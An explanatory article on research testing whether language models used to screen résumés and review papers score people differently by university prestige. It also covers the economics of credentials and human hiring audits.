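# Do language models favour graduates of prestigious universities? Evidence from hiring and evaluation

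## What it means for a language model to favour a prestigious university

Large language models are computer programs that produce text in reply to text; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. Employers use these models to screen résumés, and some reviewers of academic papers use them to draft their reports. The résumés and papers often name a university, and universities differ in institutional prestige, meaning their standing in rankings and general reputation. Researchers have begun to test whether the name alone changes the score a model gives a candidate or paper, and often it does, usually by a small amount. How much that matters depends on what the researchers varied and how they counted the result, and published studies differ on both.

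Suppose a researcher gives a model a job advertisement for a financial analyst and the résumé of someone with six years' experience and an economics degree from Harvard, and asks for a score from 0 to 100. The model returns 74. The researcher then replaces "Harvard University" with "Bridgewater State University", a public university about thirty miles away, changes nothing else, and asks again in a fresh session. The model now returns 71. Changing only one detail in this way is called a counterfactual swap, and most of the evidence on this subject comes from it.

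Since only the name differs, the three points came either from the name or from chance. A model can score the same text differently on different runs, so the researcher has to repeat both versions. If the gap persists, the name affected the score, but the test shows this only for this model, résumé, job and wording of the request. Both candidates would still get an interview if the employer interviews everyone who scores above 60. Nor does the test show which property of the name caused the gap, since Harvard is also older, richer and far more often in the news than Bridgewater State. It also doesn't settle whether the gap is unfair.

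A model that gives equal scores to two applications differing only in the university named may still favour graduates of prestigious universities, because other details, such as an internship or a rowing club, can signal a university's status and affect the score. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues describe the equivalent problem for applicants' names in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. A system that deletes names before scoring will pass any test that swaps names, but other details in the application may still let race or gender affect the score.

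Gaebler and colleagues took the method from correspondence audits, in which researchers send matched fictitious applications to real employers and compare the replies. An employer would notice if the same résumé kept arriving, but a model called afresh has no memory of earlier requests, which makes it easier to test repeatedly. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) could therefore submit each of ten manuscripts thousands of times to GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, varying only the author's name and university. They paired Harvard with Bridgewater State and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus, matching universities by state to keep geography roughly constant.

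A model's stated reasons are a poor guide to what influences its decisions, although reading them would be easier. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) covers 460 model and concept pairs in which the concept had a statistically significant effect on hiring decisions at some stage of testing. In 70 per cent of these pairs, the model cited the concept as a factor in fewer than 5 per cent of responses.

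### Degree, university, employer and class

Papers in this area use "education" and "prestige" to mean several things, including the level of a degree. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, gave invented freelance developers either a bachelor's or a master's degree and found that the difference carried little weight in the scores from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. That result doesn't show whether a model would favour a Harvard graduate over a Bridgewater State graduate with the same degree.

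In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) use "education" to mean the name of the university attended. They replaced the college on real résumés with an Ivy League, historically Black, women's or lesser-known college, and asked models for a match score from 1 to 10. Some of these swaps change more than prestige. The name of a historically Black college, for example, is also a proxy for race, meaning that it carries information about the applicant's race. For this reason, Gaebler and colleagues, who wanted to measure the effects of race and gender through applicants' names, replaced the real colleges with one of three broadly similar Texas universities, chosen at random.

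The university listed on a research paper is usually the researcher's current employer. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) varied this affiliation on 252 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. A researcher's employer and the university where they studied can differ in prestige. For example, a chemist with a Harvard doctorate may teach at Bridgewater State. The affiliation also gives information about the researcher's current laboratories and colleagues, while the degree shows that a university admitted them years earlier.

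A reader may also infer social class from a university's name, guessing that the graduate grew up with money. Swapping one university for another cannot separate that guess from a response to academic standing. To isolate the effect of class, a researcher would have to hold the university fixed and vary other signs of family background.

*When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) found that "authority" swaps changed 10.9 per cent of hiring decisions across eleven models. The authority category includes swaps such as MIT for "State University", but it also covers expert qualifications and journal rankings, so the figure does not estimate the effect of a university's name alone.

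### From a line of text to a score

A language model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The same process produces a yes or no, or a score, which is whatever follows "Score:". If the model writes out reasoning first, the score also depends on that reasoning, because it is now part of the text.

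A model's printed score can hide a small shift in its probabilities or exaggerate it. Suppose that for the Bridgewater State résumé, on a ten-point scale, the model gives 6 a probability of 0.05, 7 a probability of 0.55 and 8 a probability of 0.40. Software that always picks the most likely score prints 7. If the résumé lists Harvard instead, the probabilities might become 0.03, 0.51 and 0.46. The printed score, or hard rating, is still 7, but the average weighted by probability, or soft rating, rises from 7.35 to 7.43. A slightly larger shift would make 8 the most likely score and raise the hard rating by a whole point.

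The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next word in a very large collection of documents and adjusts its internal numbers to predict better. It doesn't need to be told that Harvard outranks Bridgewater State. Rankings, biographies and news reports mention both, and a model that predicts such documents well will learn which university names go with which careers. A model at this stage, called a base model, can continue text but does not reliably follow requests.

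Developers then train the model further on example answers and on feedback from people or other AI systems. This stage, called alignment tuning, shapes how the model answers and what it avoids. Gaebler and colleagues regard it as key to avoiding openly discriminatory answers, but warn that it may leave traces of bias that are hard to predict. Employers and reviewers use tuned models, so testing such a model measures the combined effect of both training stages.

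### Counting the difference

Here are invented scores for five résumés, each with both university names, from an employer who interviews anyone at 70 or above.

| Résumé | Harvard | Bridgewater State | Difference | Who gets an interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 88 | +2 | Both versions |
| B | 82 | 80 | +2 | Both versions |
| C | 74 | 74 | 0 | Both versions |
| D | 71 | 69 | +2 | Harvard only |
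| E | 65 | 66 | −1 | Neither |

The **mean prestige gap** is the average difference in score, here one point in Harvard's favour. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, 2026) measured this gap on a scale from 0 to 10, using four universities to separate prestige from country. Averaged over four models, candidates scored 7.76 with MIT, 7.53 with UNAM (Mexico's national university), 7.47 with Framingham State in Massachusetts and 7.45 with Guayaquil in Ecuador. The two prestigious universities averaged 0.185 points more than the other two. The most informative comparison, UNAM against Framingham State, showed a gap of only 0.058, too small to distinguish from zero.

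The **flip rate** is the share of cases in which the swap changes the decision. Only résumé D flips, so the rate is one in five, or 20 per cent. Basu and Chakraborty write it as

FR = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ′)]

where f is the model's decision, xᵢ is a case, xᵢ′ is the same case after the swap, and the bracket counts 1 when the two decisions differ and 0 when they match. Nothing in the formula records which version did better. Imagine two models that each flip ten résumés in a hundred. With the first, all ten flips favour Harvard; with the second, five go each way. Both have a flip rate of 10 per cent, but only the first puts Bridgewater State graduates at a disadvantage as a group.

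Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) observed the second pattern, which they call "symmetric instability" in *Bias in the Tails*. They had models summarise résumés under different applicants' names and then had other models score the summaries. When the scoring models saw only the evaluative sentence of each summary, changing the name flipped 9 to 10 per cent of decisions at one cut-off, but the median change in score stayed near zero and no group consistently gained. Much of this was ordinary noise. In 72 to 88 per cent of the cases where a new name changed the tone of that sentence unusually strongly, changing only the random seed also changed it unusually strongly.

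A flip rate therefore needs a baseline. When Basu and Chakraborty made harmless edits to 300 cases, changing punctuation or a single synonym, about 5 per cent of decisions flipped. Their hiring figure of 10.9 per cent is above that baseline, but their average for authority swaps across all ten fields, 5.8 per cent, is barely above it. It also helps to split flips by direction, as Macharla Vasu and colleagues did. One model they tested, QwQ-32B, moved 21.4 per cent of rejected papers up to acceptance under a highly ranked affiliation, only 3.9 percentage points more than the 17.5 per cent it moved up under a lower-ranked one.

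Whether an average score gap changes any decisions depends on the cut-off. In the table, with an average gap of one point, one in five Bridgewater State graduates loses an interview at a threshold of 70, but none does at 60. Even a large gap can leave decisions unchanged. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, and the average score from the model MiniMax-M3 fell from 72.0 to 59.5. When asked for a plain decision, the same model still shortlisted that résumé every time. Across four models, the score that best matched a "shortlist" decision ranged from 53 to 73, so the same gap can affect decisions differently from one model to another. The choice of test cases matters for the same reason. Howell and colleagues used papers already published in a leading journal, which were far from rejection, so the university's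 name was unlikely to change a decision.

The **pairwise win rate** is the share of comparisons in which the prestigious name scores higher, reported alongside the shares it loses and ties. In the table, Harvard wins 60 per cent, loses 20 and ties 20. Leaving out ties can make a small difference look large. For accepted papers, Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that hard ratings from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B favoured the highly ranked university in 1.7 per cent of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 1.1 per cent, with 97.2 per cent tied. Without the ties, the highly ranked university wins 61 per cent of comparisons and loses 39. The win rate also counts a lead of one point the same as a lead of thirty.

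Some experiments show a model two candidates side by side and ask it to choose. Banning ties can make the model appear to have a preference when it has none. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine models on résumés that differed in hints of ethnic background. When a tie was an option, seven of the nine chose it at least 94 per cent of the time. When ties were banned, the models mostly picked whichever candidate came first, and an apparent ethnic disparity emerged that disappeared once ties were allowed again. Roy and colleagues found the opposite order effect in their four models, which picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. Any side-by-side test of universities therefore has to run each pair in both orders.

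### Knowing the hierarchy, acting on it, and being wrong to

"AI prefers Harvard" could mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that a model has learned the ranking of universities, that it scores people differently because of that ranking, or that it is wrong to do so.

Learning is the easiest to show, because a researcher can ask a model to rank universities, or have it invent people and look at what it assumes. Howell and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano write 8,000 CVs for fictional academics. It gave those at prestigious universities more publications and more citations, and made them far more likely to have tenure, although in reality tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions. The model had absorbed a hierarchy and exaggerated it. But a strong association may not affect a model's scores. In the same CVs, 54.6 per cent of men and 31.1 per cent of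 women had tenure, while in the reviewing experiment an author's gender changed average quality scores by 0.3 per cent or less. The two experiments used different OpenAI models, which weakens the comparison, but Chen and Xiao found a similar pattern within one set of models. These could identify ethnic background from hobbies and community work about three-quarters of the time, yet the groups' suitability scores differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100.

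Showing that a model acts on the hierarchy requires a counterfactual swap, repeated runs, a harmless edit for comparison and preferably more than one way of asking. A null result also requires proof that the test could have detected an effect. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, which studied race and gender through names, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) planted differences of known size in their data and checked whether their analysis recovered them. The analysis reliably recovered the larger differences but not the smallest. The researchers also asked five models what a request was for. When the candidates were identical except for their names, the models described the request as a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. Two résumés that differ only in naming Harvard or Bridgewater State look just as contrived, and a model may treat them differently from real applications.

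No experiment on a model can establish by itself that acting on prestige is wrong. That judgement also depends on what the score is meant to measure and whether the university's name predicts it. Howell and colleagues argue that a paper's text is the same whoever wrote it, so the affiliation adds no information about the work and a lower score for a less prestigious one is bias. This is persuasive for a paper, because the reviewer has the whole work, though Howell and colleagues accept that affiliation may be a rough guide to research capacity in laboratory-heavy fields. The argument is less persuasive for a résumé, because an employer is judging a person from a page or two, and the university's name might indicate something the résumé leaves out. Using a group's average to judge a person when direct evidence about them is incomplete is statistical discrimination, and its accuracy here depends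 on how well university names predict performance.

A university's name might predict job performance quite well and still be an unfair basis for a score, if part of what it predicts comes from the money that got the applicant there. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache class the use of prestige as partly justified in hiring and scholarships but unjustified in business loans, which is a moral judgement that measuring accuracy cannot confirm.

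## Why university names carry status, and how much they predict

Economists and sociologists have several explanations for the status of university names. Under nearly all of them, an employer who knows only that one applicant went to Harvard and another to Bridgewater State will prefer the Harvard graduate. The explanations differ on what the name stands for, and so on whether the employer should still have that preference after reading the rest of the résumé.

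### What a name might stand for

The simplest explanation is that better universities teach more. In *Human Capital* (1964), the economist Gary Becker treated education as an investment that people make because it raises their productivity, and so their pay. If Harvard adds more skill than Bridgewater State, an employer who sees only the university's name has good reason to prefer the Harvard graduate. Once the employer can measure a skill directly, such as building a financial model, it no longer matters where the applicant learned it.

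In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) showed that education could raise wages even if it taught nothing. In Spence's example, an employer cannot tell how productive applicants are until after hiring them. Some applicants produce work worth 1 and others produce work worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1, counting effort as well as money, and costs the more productive applicants 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting 1.5 units would leave a less productive applicant with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 they would earn without it. It would leave a more productive applicant with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. Only the more productive applicants therefore get the education, so the employer's belief that educated people produce more is correct, even though they learned nothing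 useful.

Spence noted that education in his signalling model could include the "institution attended" as well as years of study. For a university's name to work as a signal, a place there must be easier or less expensive to get for people who will be good at the job than for others. Employers then prefer its graduates because getting in suggests they will be good at the job. Rich parents can also make a place easier to get or afford, and the more they do so, the less an employer can learn from the name.

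In the model, an education requirement can also persist when it carries no information about productivity. Suppose half the applicants are of each type, and the employer pays 1.5, the average productivity, to anyone with 0.4 units of education and 1 to anyone without. Everyone gets the 0.4 units, because the less productive then net 1.1 and the more productive 1.3, both more than the 1 they would get without it. The employer therefore never sees how anyone without the education would perform, and can't learn that the requirement is unnecessary. Similarly, a firm that interviews only Harvard graduates never finds out how other applicants would have done.

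Sociologists have put more weight on who controls good jobs. Randall Collins argued in *The Credential Society* (1979) that employers' educational requirements had risen faster than the skills their jobs demanded, and that people learn most jobs by doing them. He saw degrees as a kind of currency that educated groups use to reserve good positions for people like themselves. On this view, an employer might favour Harvard graduates because the firm's managers went there or somewhere similar, and better evidence about applicants' skills would do little to change that.

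Pierre Bourdieu traced the advantage back to the family. Children of educated parents learn at home the vocabulary, tastes and manners that schools reward, which Bourdieu called cultural capital. In a passage in New Learning Online's *Pierre Bourdieu on Cultural Capital*, he wrote that schooling "tends to reinforce and to consecrate" the inequalities children arrive with. In *Les trois états du capital culturel* (1979), he compared academic qualifications to coins, whose value depends little on who holds them. An employer can accept a qualification without asking how the applicant came to earn it, and so treats as merit something that partly reflects the applicant's parents. A university's name may still predict success at work if workplaces reward the same manners that schools do.

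When a famous scientist and an unknown one work together, or make the same discovery separately, the famous one gets a disproportionate share of the credit. Robert Merton, a sociologist of science, named this pattern in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968). Credit attracts money, students and good colleagues, which help produce more work that deserves credit, so two equally able people can end up with very different achievements. A prestigious university name would then predict achievement quite well, partly because earlier employers and funders had favoured people who had it.

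These explanations are compatible, and each probably describes part of what happens. But they have different implications for an employer who has a full résumé to read. In Becker's and Spence's accounts, employers use the university's name to make up for information they lack, so they should rely on it less as they learn more about the applicant.

### How much weight a name should get

Economists who study statistical discrimination have a formula for filling that gap, which goes back to work by Edmund Phelps in 1972:

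estimated skill = (1 − g) × school average + g × individual evidence

The individual evidence is the level of skill that the résumé suggests without the university's name. This evidence varies among graduates of the same school, and its reliability, g, is the share of that variation, from 0 to 1, that reflects real differences in skill rather than error.

Suppose graduates of one university average 60 on a scale of skill and graduates of another average 50. Two applicants, one from each, have otherwise identical résumés that suggest a skill of 70. If g is 0.5, the employer should estimate 65 for the first applicant and 60 for the second, a difference of 5 points. If g is 0.9, the estimates are 69 and 68, a difference of 1 point.

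The value of g falls as the evidence gets noisier. If skill within each university has a standard deviation of 10 points and the error in reading a résumé also has a standard deviation of 10, then g = 10²/(10² + 10²) = 0.5. An employer who averaged nine independent pieces of evidence of that quality, such as work samples and references, would raise g to 0.9.

When two résumés are identical except for the university, the name should still affect an estimate of each candidate's ability, unless the résumés measure ability perfectly or the two universities' graduates are equally able on average. But the name should count for less as direct evidence grows. It should count for little when a candidate has years of documented work, or when a reviewer has a complete paper to read.

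The formula is easy to misuse because it depends on correct averages. An employer who thinks the second university's average is 40, when it is 50, will double the estimated gap between the two applicants at any value of g. Howell and colleagues found similar exaggeration when they had a model invent academics' CVs. The averages also have to describe the people who apply for this job, who may differ from graduates in general. If only the strongest Bridgewater State graduates apply to an investment bank, the gap between the two groups of applicants could be much smaller than the gap between the universities.

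A university's name also helps people get the other things on their résumés. Suppose a bank recruits interns on Harvard's campus but not on Bridgewater State's. The internship is then harder for a Bridgewater State student to get, so it may be stronger evidence of that student's skill. An employer who adds points for the internship and more points for Harvard counts the same advantage twice. In such a case, if two résumés are otherwise identical, the right adjustment could even favour the Bridgewater State graduate.

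Even when the averages are correct, anyone who judges graduates by them will misjudge many individuals. With the figures above, if one graduate is picked at random from each university, the one from the lower-scoring university will be more skilled about a quarter of the time.

### What an elite university does for its graduates

The 60 and the 50 are invented, and no one has measured general job skill for every university. Researchers have much better data on earnings. Graduates of selective universities earn more on average, but these universities also pick students who would probably have done well anywhere. A study has to separate the effect of attending the university from the effect of that selection.

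Dale and Krueger (2002), in *Estimating the Payoff to Attending a More Selective College*, used admissions decisions to help separate a college's effect on earnings from its students' ability. Suppose the University of Pennsylvania and the less selective Pennsylvania State University both admitted the same two students, and one chose Penn while the other chose Penn State. Admissions officers reached the same decisions about both students after reading essays and references that the researchers never saw. If the Penn graduate later earns more, a difference in ability is less likely to be the reason.

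The data covered the 1995 earnings of 14,238 full-time workers who had entered one of 30 American colleges in 1976. Among workers with similar family backgrounds and scores on the SAT, an admissions test, those who had attended a college with an average SAT score 100 points higher earned 7.6 per cent more. Dale and Krueger could match 6,335 of the workers with someone who had received the same admission decisions from equally selective colleges. Among these matched workers, a 100-point higher college average went with 1.6 per cent lower earnings, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate was precise enough to rule out a gain of about 3 per cent.

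Students from low-income families were an exception, and did earn more if they attended a selective college. Attending a college that charged more also raised earnings. Dale and Krueger's later paper, *Estimating the Effects of College Characteristics over the Career* (2014), used government earnings records to follow the same cohort to 2007 and added students who entered college in 1989. The effects of selectivity were again generally close to zero, but remained large for Black and Hispanic students. An earlier version, *Estimating the Return to College Selectivity over the Career* (2011), also found large effects for students whose parents had less education. A prestigious name may help most when people lack other ways to meet or reassure employers, though these studies can't confirm this explanation.

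Dale and Krueger acknowledged that their method has a weakness, since someone who turns down Penn for Penn State may know something about their own prospects that no admissions officer does. In a survey article discussed in Bet On It's *Hoxby vs. Dale-Krueger on the Selectivity Premium*, the economist Caroline Hoxby objected more harshly that the result depends on a small group who made an odd choice. In Dale and Krueger's data, 38 per cent of students with more than one offer did not choose the most selective university that admitted them, though some of them gave up very little selectivity.

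Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2023), in *Diversifying Society's Leaders*, avoided the problem by studying whom colleges chose from their waiting lists. They linked admissions files to tax records and looked at applicants on the waiting lists of "Ivy-Plus" colleges (the eight in the Ivy League plus Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford). These colleges admit about 3 per cent of the people on their waiting lists, often for reasons such as needing a particular instrument for the orchestra. To check that those admitted were not simply more promising, the researchers looked at how other Ivy-Plus colleges had judged the same people. Applicants admitted from one college's waiting list were no more likely than those it turned down to have won a place at another.

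The table shows the resulting estimates for students who attend an Ivy-Plus college, and for the same students had they gone to a highly selective state university such as Berkeley or Michigan.

| Outcome | State university | Ivy-Plus college |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of reaching the top 1% of earners by age 33 | 10.4% | 15.0% |
| Attending an elite graduate school at 28 | 6.2% | 11.7% |
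| Working at a prestigious firm | 8.0% | 24.5% |

The first row is a prediction based on each person's employer or graduate school at age 25, because few of the students had reached 33. The published version, *Diversifying Society's Leaders* (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2026), puts the increase in the chance of reaching the top 1 per cent at 50 per cent, down from about 60. The chance of attending an elite graduate school still nearly doubled, and the chance of working at a prestigious firm almost tripled.

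Average earnings, however, hardly changed, just as Dale and Krueger had found. The two results are compatible because the gains come at the very top. Suppose five graduates in a hundred move from the 95th percentile of earners to the 99th. The share in the top 1 per cent rises by five points, but the group's average rank rises by only 0.2. Dale and Krueger were even less likely to detect such gains because their survey put everyone earning more than $200,000 in a single band. Chetty and colleagues found that Ivy-Plus graduates were 1.4 times as likely as similar state graduates to earn between the 99th and 99.5th percentiles, and nearly four times as likely to be above the 99.99th. Prestigious firms, as the researchers define them, also do not pay exceptionally well, so a job at one need not raise earnings.

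The near-zero effect on average earnings does not fit easily with either Becker's or Spence's theory. If Penn taught more than Penn State, or if employers paid for its name, its graduates should earn more than equally able graduates of Penn State. The statistical discrimination formula could explain the result, because it implies that employers rely less on a university's name as they gain direct evidence about a worker. Dale and Krueger measured earnings nearly twenty years after their subjects started college, when employers had plenty of such evidence. At the top of the earnings distribution, however, the advantage grew with age. In the waiting-list comparison, the gap in reaching the top 1 per cent was near zero at age 25 and about five percentage points at 33. This pattern seems closer to Merton's account, in which an early opportunity leads to later ones.

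Some students benefit more than others from admission to an elite programme. *Elite Colleges and Upward Mobility to Top Jobs and Top Incomes* (Zimmerman, 2019) compared applicants just above and just below the admission cut-offs for elite business-focused degrees in Chile. Admission raised the number of senior positions students later held at publicly traded firms by 44 per cent. The gains went to men from expensive private schools, while women and students from other schools had no measurable gains. Differences in teaching would not easily explain this pattern, since all the students took the same classes. However, Chetty and colleagues found similar benefits for students from rich and poor families, so the Chilean result may not hold in the United States.

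### Whether the name predicts good work

High pay and a job at a famous firm don't measure how well someone does the job. Chetty and colleagues counted a firm as prestigious if it employed an unusually large share of Ivy-Plus graduates, given what it paid. Attending an Ivy-Plus college triples a student's chance of working at such a firm. This shows that these firms recruit heavily from the colleges or that the graduates want to work there, but not that the firms are right to prefer them. An employer who cited Harvard graduates' careers to justify preferring them would be relying partly on other employers' preference for Harvard.

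There is much less evidence on the quality of graduates' work. In *Graduates of Elite Universities Get Paid More. Do They Perform Better?* (2020), Vasyl Taras and colleagues followed about 28,000 students from 294 universities who worked on business projects in international teams. Students from higher-ranked universities did better, but only by about 1.9 per cent for every 1,000 places in a world ranking. The student projects lasted only a couple of months, so the result is only a rough guide to performance at work. It suggests that differences of a few dozen places, which recruiters may take seriously, predict very little.

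Academic hiring is circular in the same way as hiring at elite firms, but on a larger scale. *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* (Hunter Wapman and colleagues, 2022) traced where American academics had earned their doctorates. According to a caption reproduced by Inside Higher Ed, eight universities had trained a fifth of the 238,676 academics counted, while the 308 that trained the fewest accounted for another fifth. Times Higher Education's *US universities rarely hire below their level of prestige* (2022) reported that one in eight academics had studied at five institutions, and that universities rarely hired from institutions less prestigious than themselves.

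Such concentration could arise because hiring committees favour famous names, or because a few universities attract and train the best researchers. Daniel Larremore, who co-wrote the study, told Matteo Rini of *Physics Magazine* that a meritocratic system would also produce centres of excellence, and suggested controlled trials to find out more. Counting who gets hired cannot separate the two explanations. The difference matters to academics looking for work, because a university's name is informative about the quality of their research only under the second explanation.

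### What admission measures

The best argument for using a university's name is that admissions officers see test scores, school grades, essays and references, most of which never appear on a résumé. Chetty and colleagues found that test scores and the colleges' academic ratings of applicants were highly predictive of later success. They also estimated that about 40 per cent of the gap between Ivy-Plus and state graduates in reaching the top 1 per cent came from the colleges selecting stronger students, and the rest from attending. An employer with 500 applications from new graduates, few of whom have worked before, can use the name as a quick summary of an assessment that would be expensive to repeat. An employer that ignored the name might rely on something worse, such as unpaid internships or a friend's recommendation.

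But that assessment also favours applicants with rich parents. Among applicants with the same test scores, those from families in the top 1 per cent of incomes, above $611,000 a year, were 58 per cent more likely to get into an Ivy-Plus college than those from middle-class families. Chetty and colleagues attributed 46 per cent of this advantage to preference for the children of alumni, 24 per cent to the recruitment of athletes, and the rest to higher ratings for non-academic qualities such as leadership and extracurricular activities. Applicants from non-religious private schools got especially high non-academic ratings, though their academic ratings were no higher than those of other applicants with the same test scores.

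Athletes, children of alumni and applicants with high non-academic ratings did no better after college than comparable applicants, and sometimes worse, once the researchers accounted for the benefit of the college itself. Bourdieu's claim that schools turn family advantage into certified merit fits this part of admissions closely, but it fits selective public universities much less well, because rich applicants there had no advantage over others with the same scores. Berkeley's name may therefore indicate academic ability more reliably than Harvard's.

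An employer who prefers Ivy-Plus graduates extends these admissions advantages into the labour market. Fewer than one American in 200 attends an Ivy-Plus college, but the twelve colleges educated more than a tenth of the chief executives of the 500 largest companies and a quarter of senators. If the colleges dropped the three preferences and filled the freed places with students whose test scores matched those of the current class, the share of students from the bottom 95 per cent of family incomes would rise by 8.8 percentage points, according to the published article, as quoted in Conversable Economist's *How Selective Universities Can Increase Socioeconomic Diversity* (2026).

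An employer can get much of the useful information in a university's name from other sources. Chetty and colleagues compared colleges after adjusting for students' test scores, family income, race, gender and home state. Most of the remaining differences in graduates' chances of reaching the top 1 per cent of earners came from attending the college, and only a small part came from unmeasured differences between the students. So an employer who already knows an applicant's test scores and background may learn little more about their ability from the university's name, though the name could still indicate better training or contacts. Few résumés list test scores, but any employer can ask for a short work sample, which measures something closer to the job.

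The case for using the university's name is therefore strongest for new graduates with almost nothing else on their résumés. It is much weaker for someone like the financial analyst with six years' experience, whose employers have watched them work for longer than any university did. Even for new graduates, the evidence supports only a modest adjustment, because no one has shown that the differences in job performance are large. It does not support interviewing only graduates of certain universities, and an employer that did so would also be unable to discover that the rule was wrong.

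## How human recruiters and reviewers respond to university names

For decades, researchers have run experiments on how employers and journal referees respond to university names, and the results provide a baseline for judging language models. The experiments show that people respond to the most famous names in at least some settings, but that many employers filling ordinary jobs pay little attention to which university an applicant attended.

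### How a correspondence audit works

In early field experiments on hiring discrimination, actors applied for jobs in person, and nobody could be sure that two actors had behaved identically. Around 1970, the British researchers Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke sent employers matched written applications instead, so they could control everything the employers saw.

The best-known correspondence audit is Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés, each with a distinctively white or distinctively Black name. Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the applicants with white names and 6.45 per cent of those with Black names. Because the names were assigned at random, differences between the résumés cannot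 explain the gap.

Bertrand and Mullainathan also varied the quality of the résumés. Better résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 per cent for applicants with white-sounding names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 per cent for those with Black-sounding names. The value of a credential can depend on the holder's perceived race, which is one reason later researchers varied universities and race together.

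In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) analysed 36,880 applications they had sent to 9,220 job advertisements in 2016 and 2017. They sent four résumés to each advertisement, at most one a day, and listed a different university on each so that the employer would not notice how similar the résumés were. However, all twelve universities were flagship public ones, so the study does not compare elite names with ordinary ones.

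Even a perfectly run audit can mislead, because employers call back only applicants who seem likely to meet some minimum standard of skill. Suppose that, among applicants with the same résumé, graduates of two universities both average 60 on a scale of skill, and an employer wants at least 70. If the standard deviation is 5 at one university and 10 at the other, about 2 per cent of the first group and 16 per cent of the second meet that standard. The employer has reason to call the second group more often, even though average skill is the same. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised this problem in 1993, and it applies to university names as much as to race.

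### University names on job applications

The clearest evidence that employers favour elite names comes from the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis. In *Discrimination in the Credential Society* (2015), Gaddis applied for 1,008 jobs on a national website with matched pairs of invented candidates. Some had degrees from Harvard, Stanford or Duke. Others had degrees from a less selective public university in the same state: Massachusetts at Amherst, California at Riverside, or North Carolina at Greensboro. Employers responded at these rates:

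| Candidate's name | Elite university | Less selective university | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 17.5% | 11.4% | 6.1 points |
| Black | 12.9% | 6.5% | 6.4 points |

An elite degree raised the response rate by about six percentage points for both Black and white candidates, almost doubling the rate for Black candidates. The headline of the University of Michigan's *African-Americans with 'elite' college degrees have little advantage in job market* (2015) is therefore misleading. However, an elite degree only brought Black candidates to roughly the level of white candidates from less selective universities. The jobs for which employers responded to Black candidates also paid less.

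The effect fades among less prestigious universities. For *The Value of Postsecondary Credentials in the Labor Market*, Deming, Yuchtman and colleagues (2015) sent 10,492 résumés to business and health employers in five large American cities. They mainly studied for-profit colleges, which are private businesses and often teach online, but they also compared more and less selective public universities. For each business job that required a bachelor's degree, they sent two résumés listing public universities and two listing for-profit ones. All the applicants were new graduates with six years of work experience copied from real résumés.

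| University on the résumé | Callback rate | Teaching spending per student |
|---|---|---|
| More selective public | 8.5% | $21,431 |
| Less selective public | 8.5% | $5,257 |
| Local for-profit | 7.8% | $4,670 |
| Online for-profit | 6.3% | $1,258 |

Employers called back fewer graduates of online for-profit colleges, and Deming and colleagues argue that callback rates follow differences in quality, measured by spending and graduation rates. This explains the results for online for-profit colleges better than those for public universities. The more selective public universities spent four times as much on teaching as the less selective ones, but their graduates got no more callbacks.

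The difference in callback rates varied with salary. For jobs with an expected salary above $65,000, graduates of the more selective public universities had a callback rate almost four percentage points higher than graduates of the less selective ones. For the lowest-paid jobs, graduates of the more selective universities had a slightly lower rate. Employers may expect strong candidates to turn down a low-paid job or leave it soon, so the lack of a callback does not always mean that the employer had a poor opinion of the applicant.

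Gaddis tested a different part of the university hierarchy from Deming and colleagues, which may explain why their findings seem to disagree. In California, Deming and colleagues used University of California campuses as their more selective group. Gaddis used one of those campuses, Riverside, as a less selective university and compared it with Stanford. Employers could easily prefer Stanford to Riverside while caring little about the difference between Riverside and a California State University campus. If so, they give extra credit to a few names at the top and mark down a few at the bottom, rather than lowering their opinion gradually down a ranking.

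For some jobs, the college's name hardly matters. In *Understanding employers' responses to for-profit colleges* (Work in Progress, 2016), Nicole Deterding and David Pedulla describe applying for clerical and administrative jobs with associate's degrees, which usually take two years. Some of the degrees came from a college that did not exist, yet employers contacted these applicants as often as those from real colleges. An employer who had looked up the college would presumably have rejected them. In *Do Employers Prefer Workers Who Attend For‐Profit Colleges?* (2015), Darolia, Koedel and colleagues sent almost 9,000 résumés to openings in six occupational categories and likewise found no preference between for-profit colleges and public community colleges. Applicants with an associate's degree from either kind of college did no better than those with no college education.

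In *Does prestige lead to discrimination in the labor market?*, Mihut submitted 2,400 applications for IT and accounting jobs in the United States, Britain and Australia. Mihut separately varied the prestige of the applicant's university and how well the applicant's skills matched the job. The well-matched IT applicant, for example, had two relevant internships and a degree in a related field. In a later seminar on the study, *Does university prestige lead to discrimination in the labour market?*, Mihut concluded that employers in these skill-intensive sectors paid no particular attention to prestige when filling entry-level jobs. This result is harder to attribute to a narrow range of prestige among the universities, because the prestigious ones ranked in the world's top 100.

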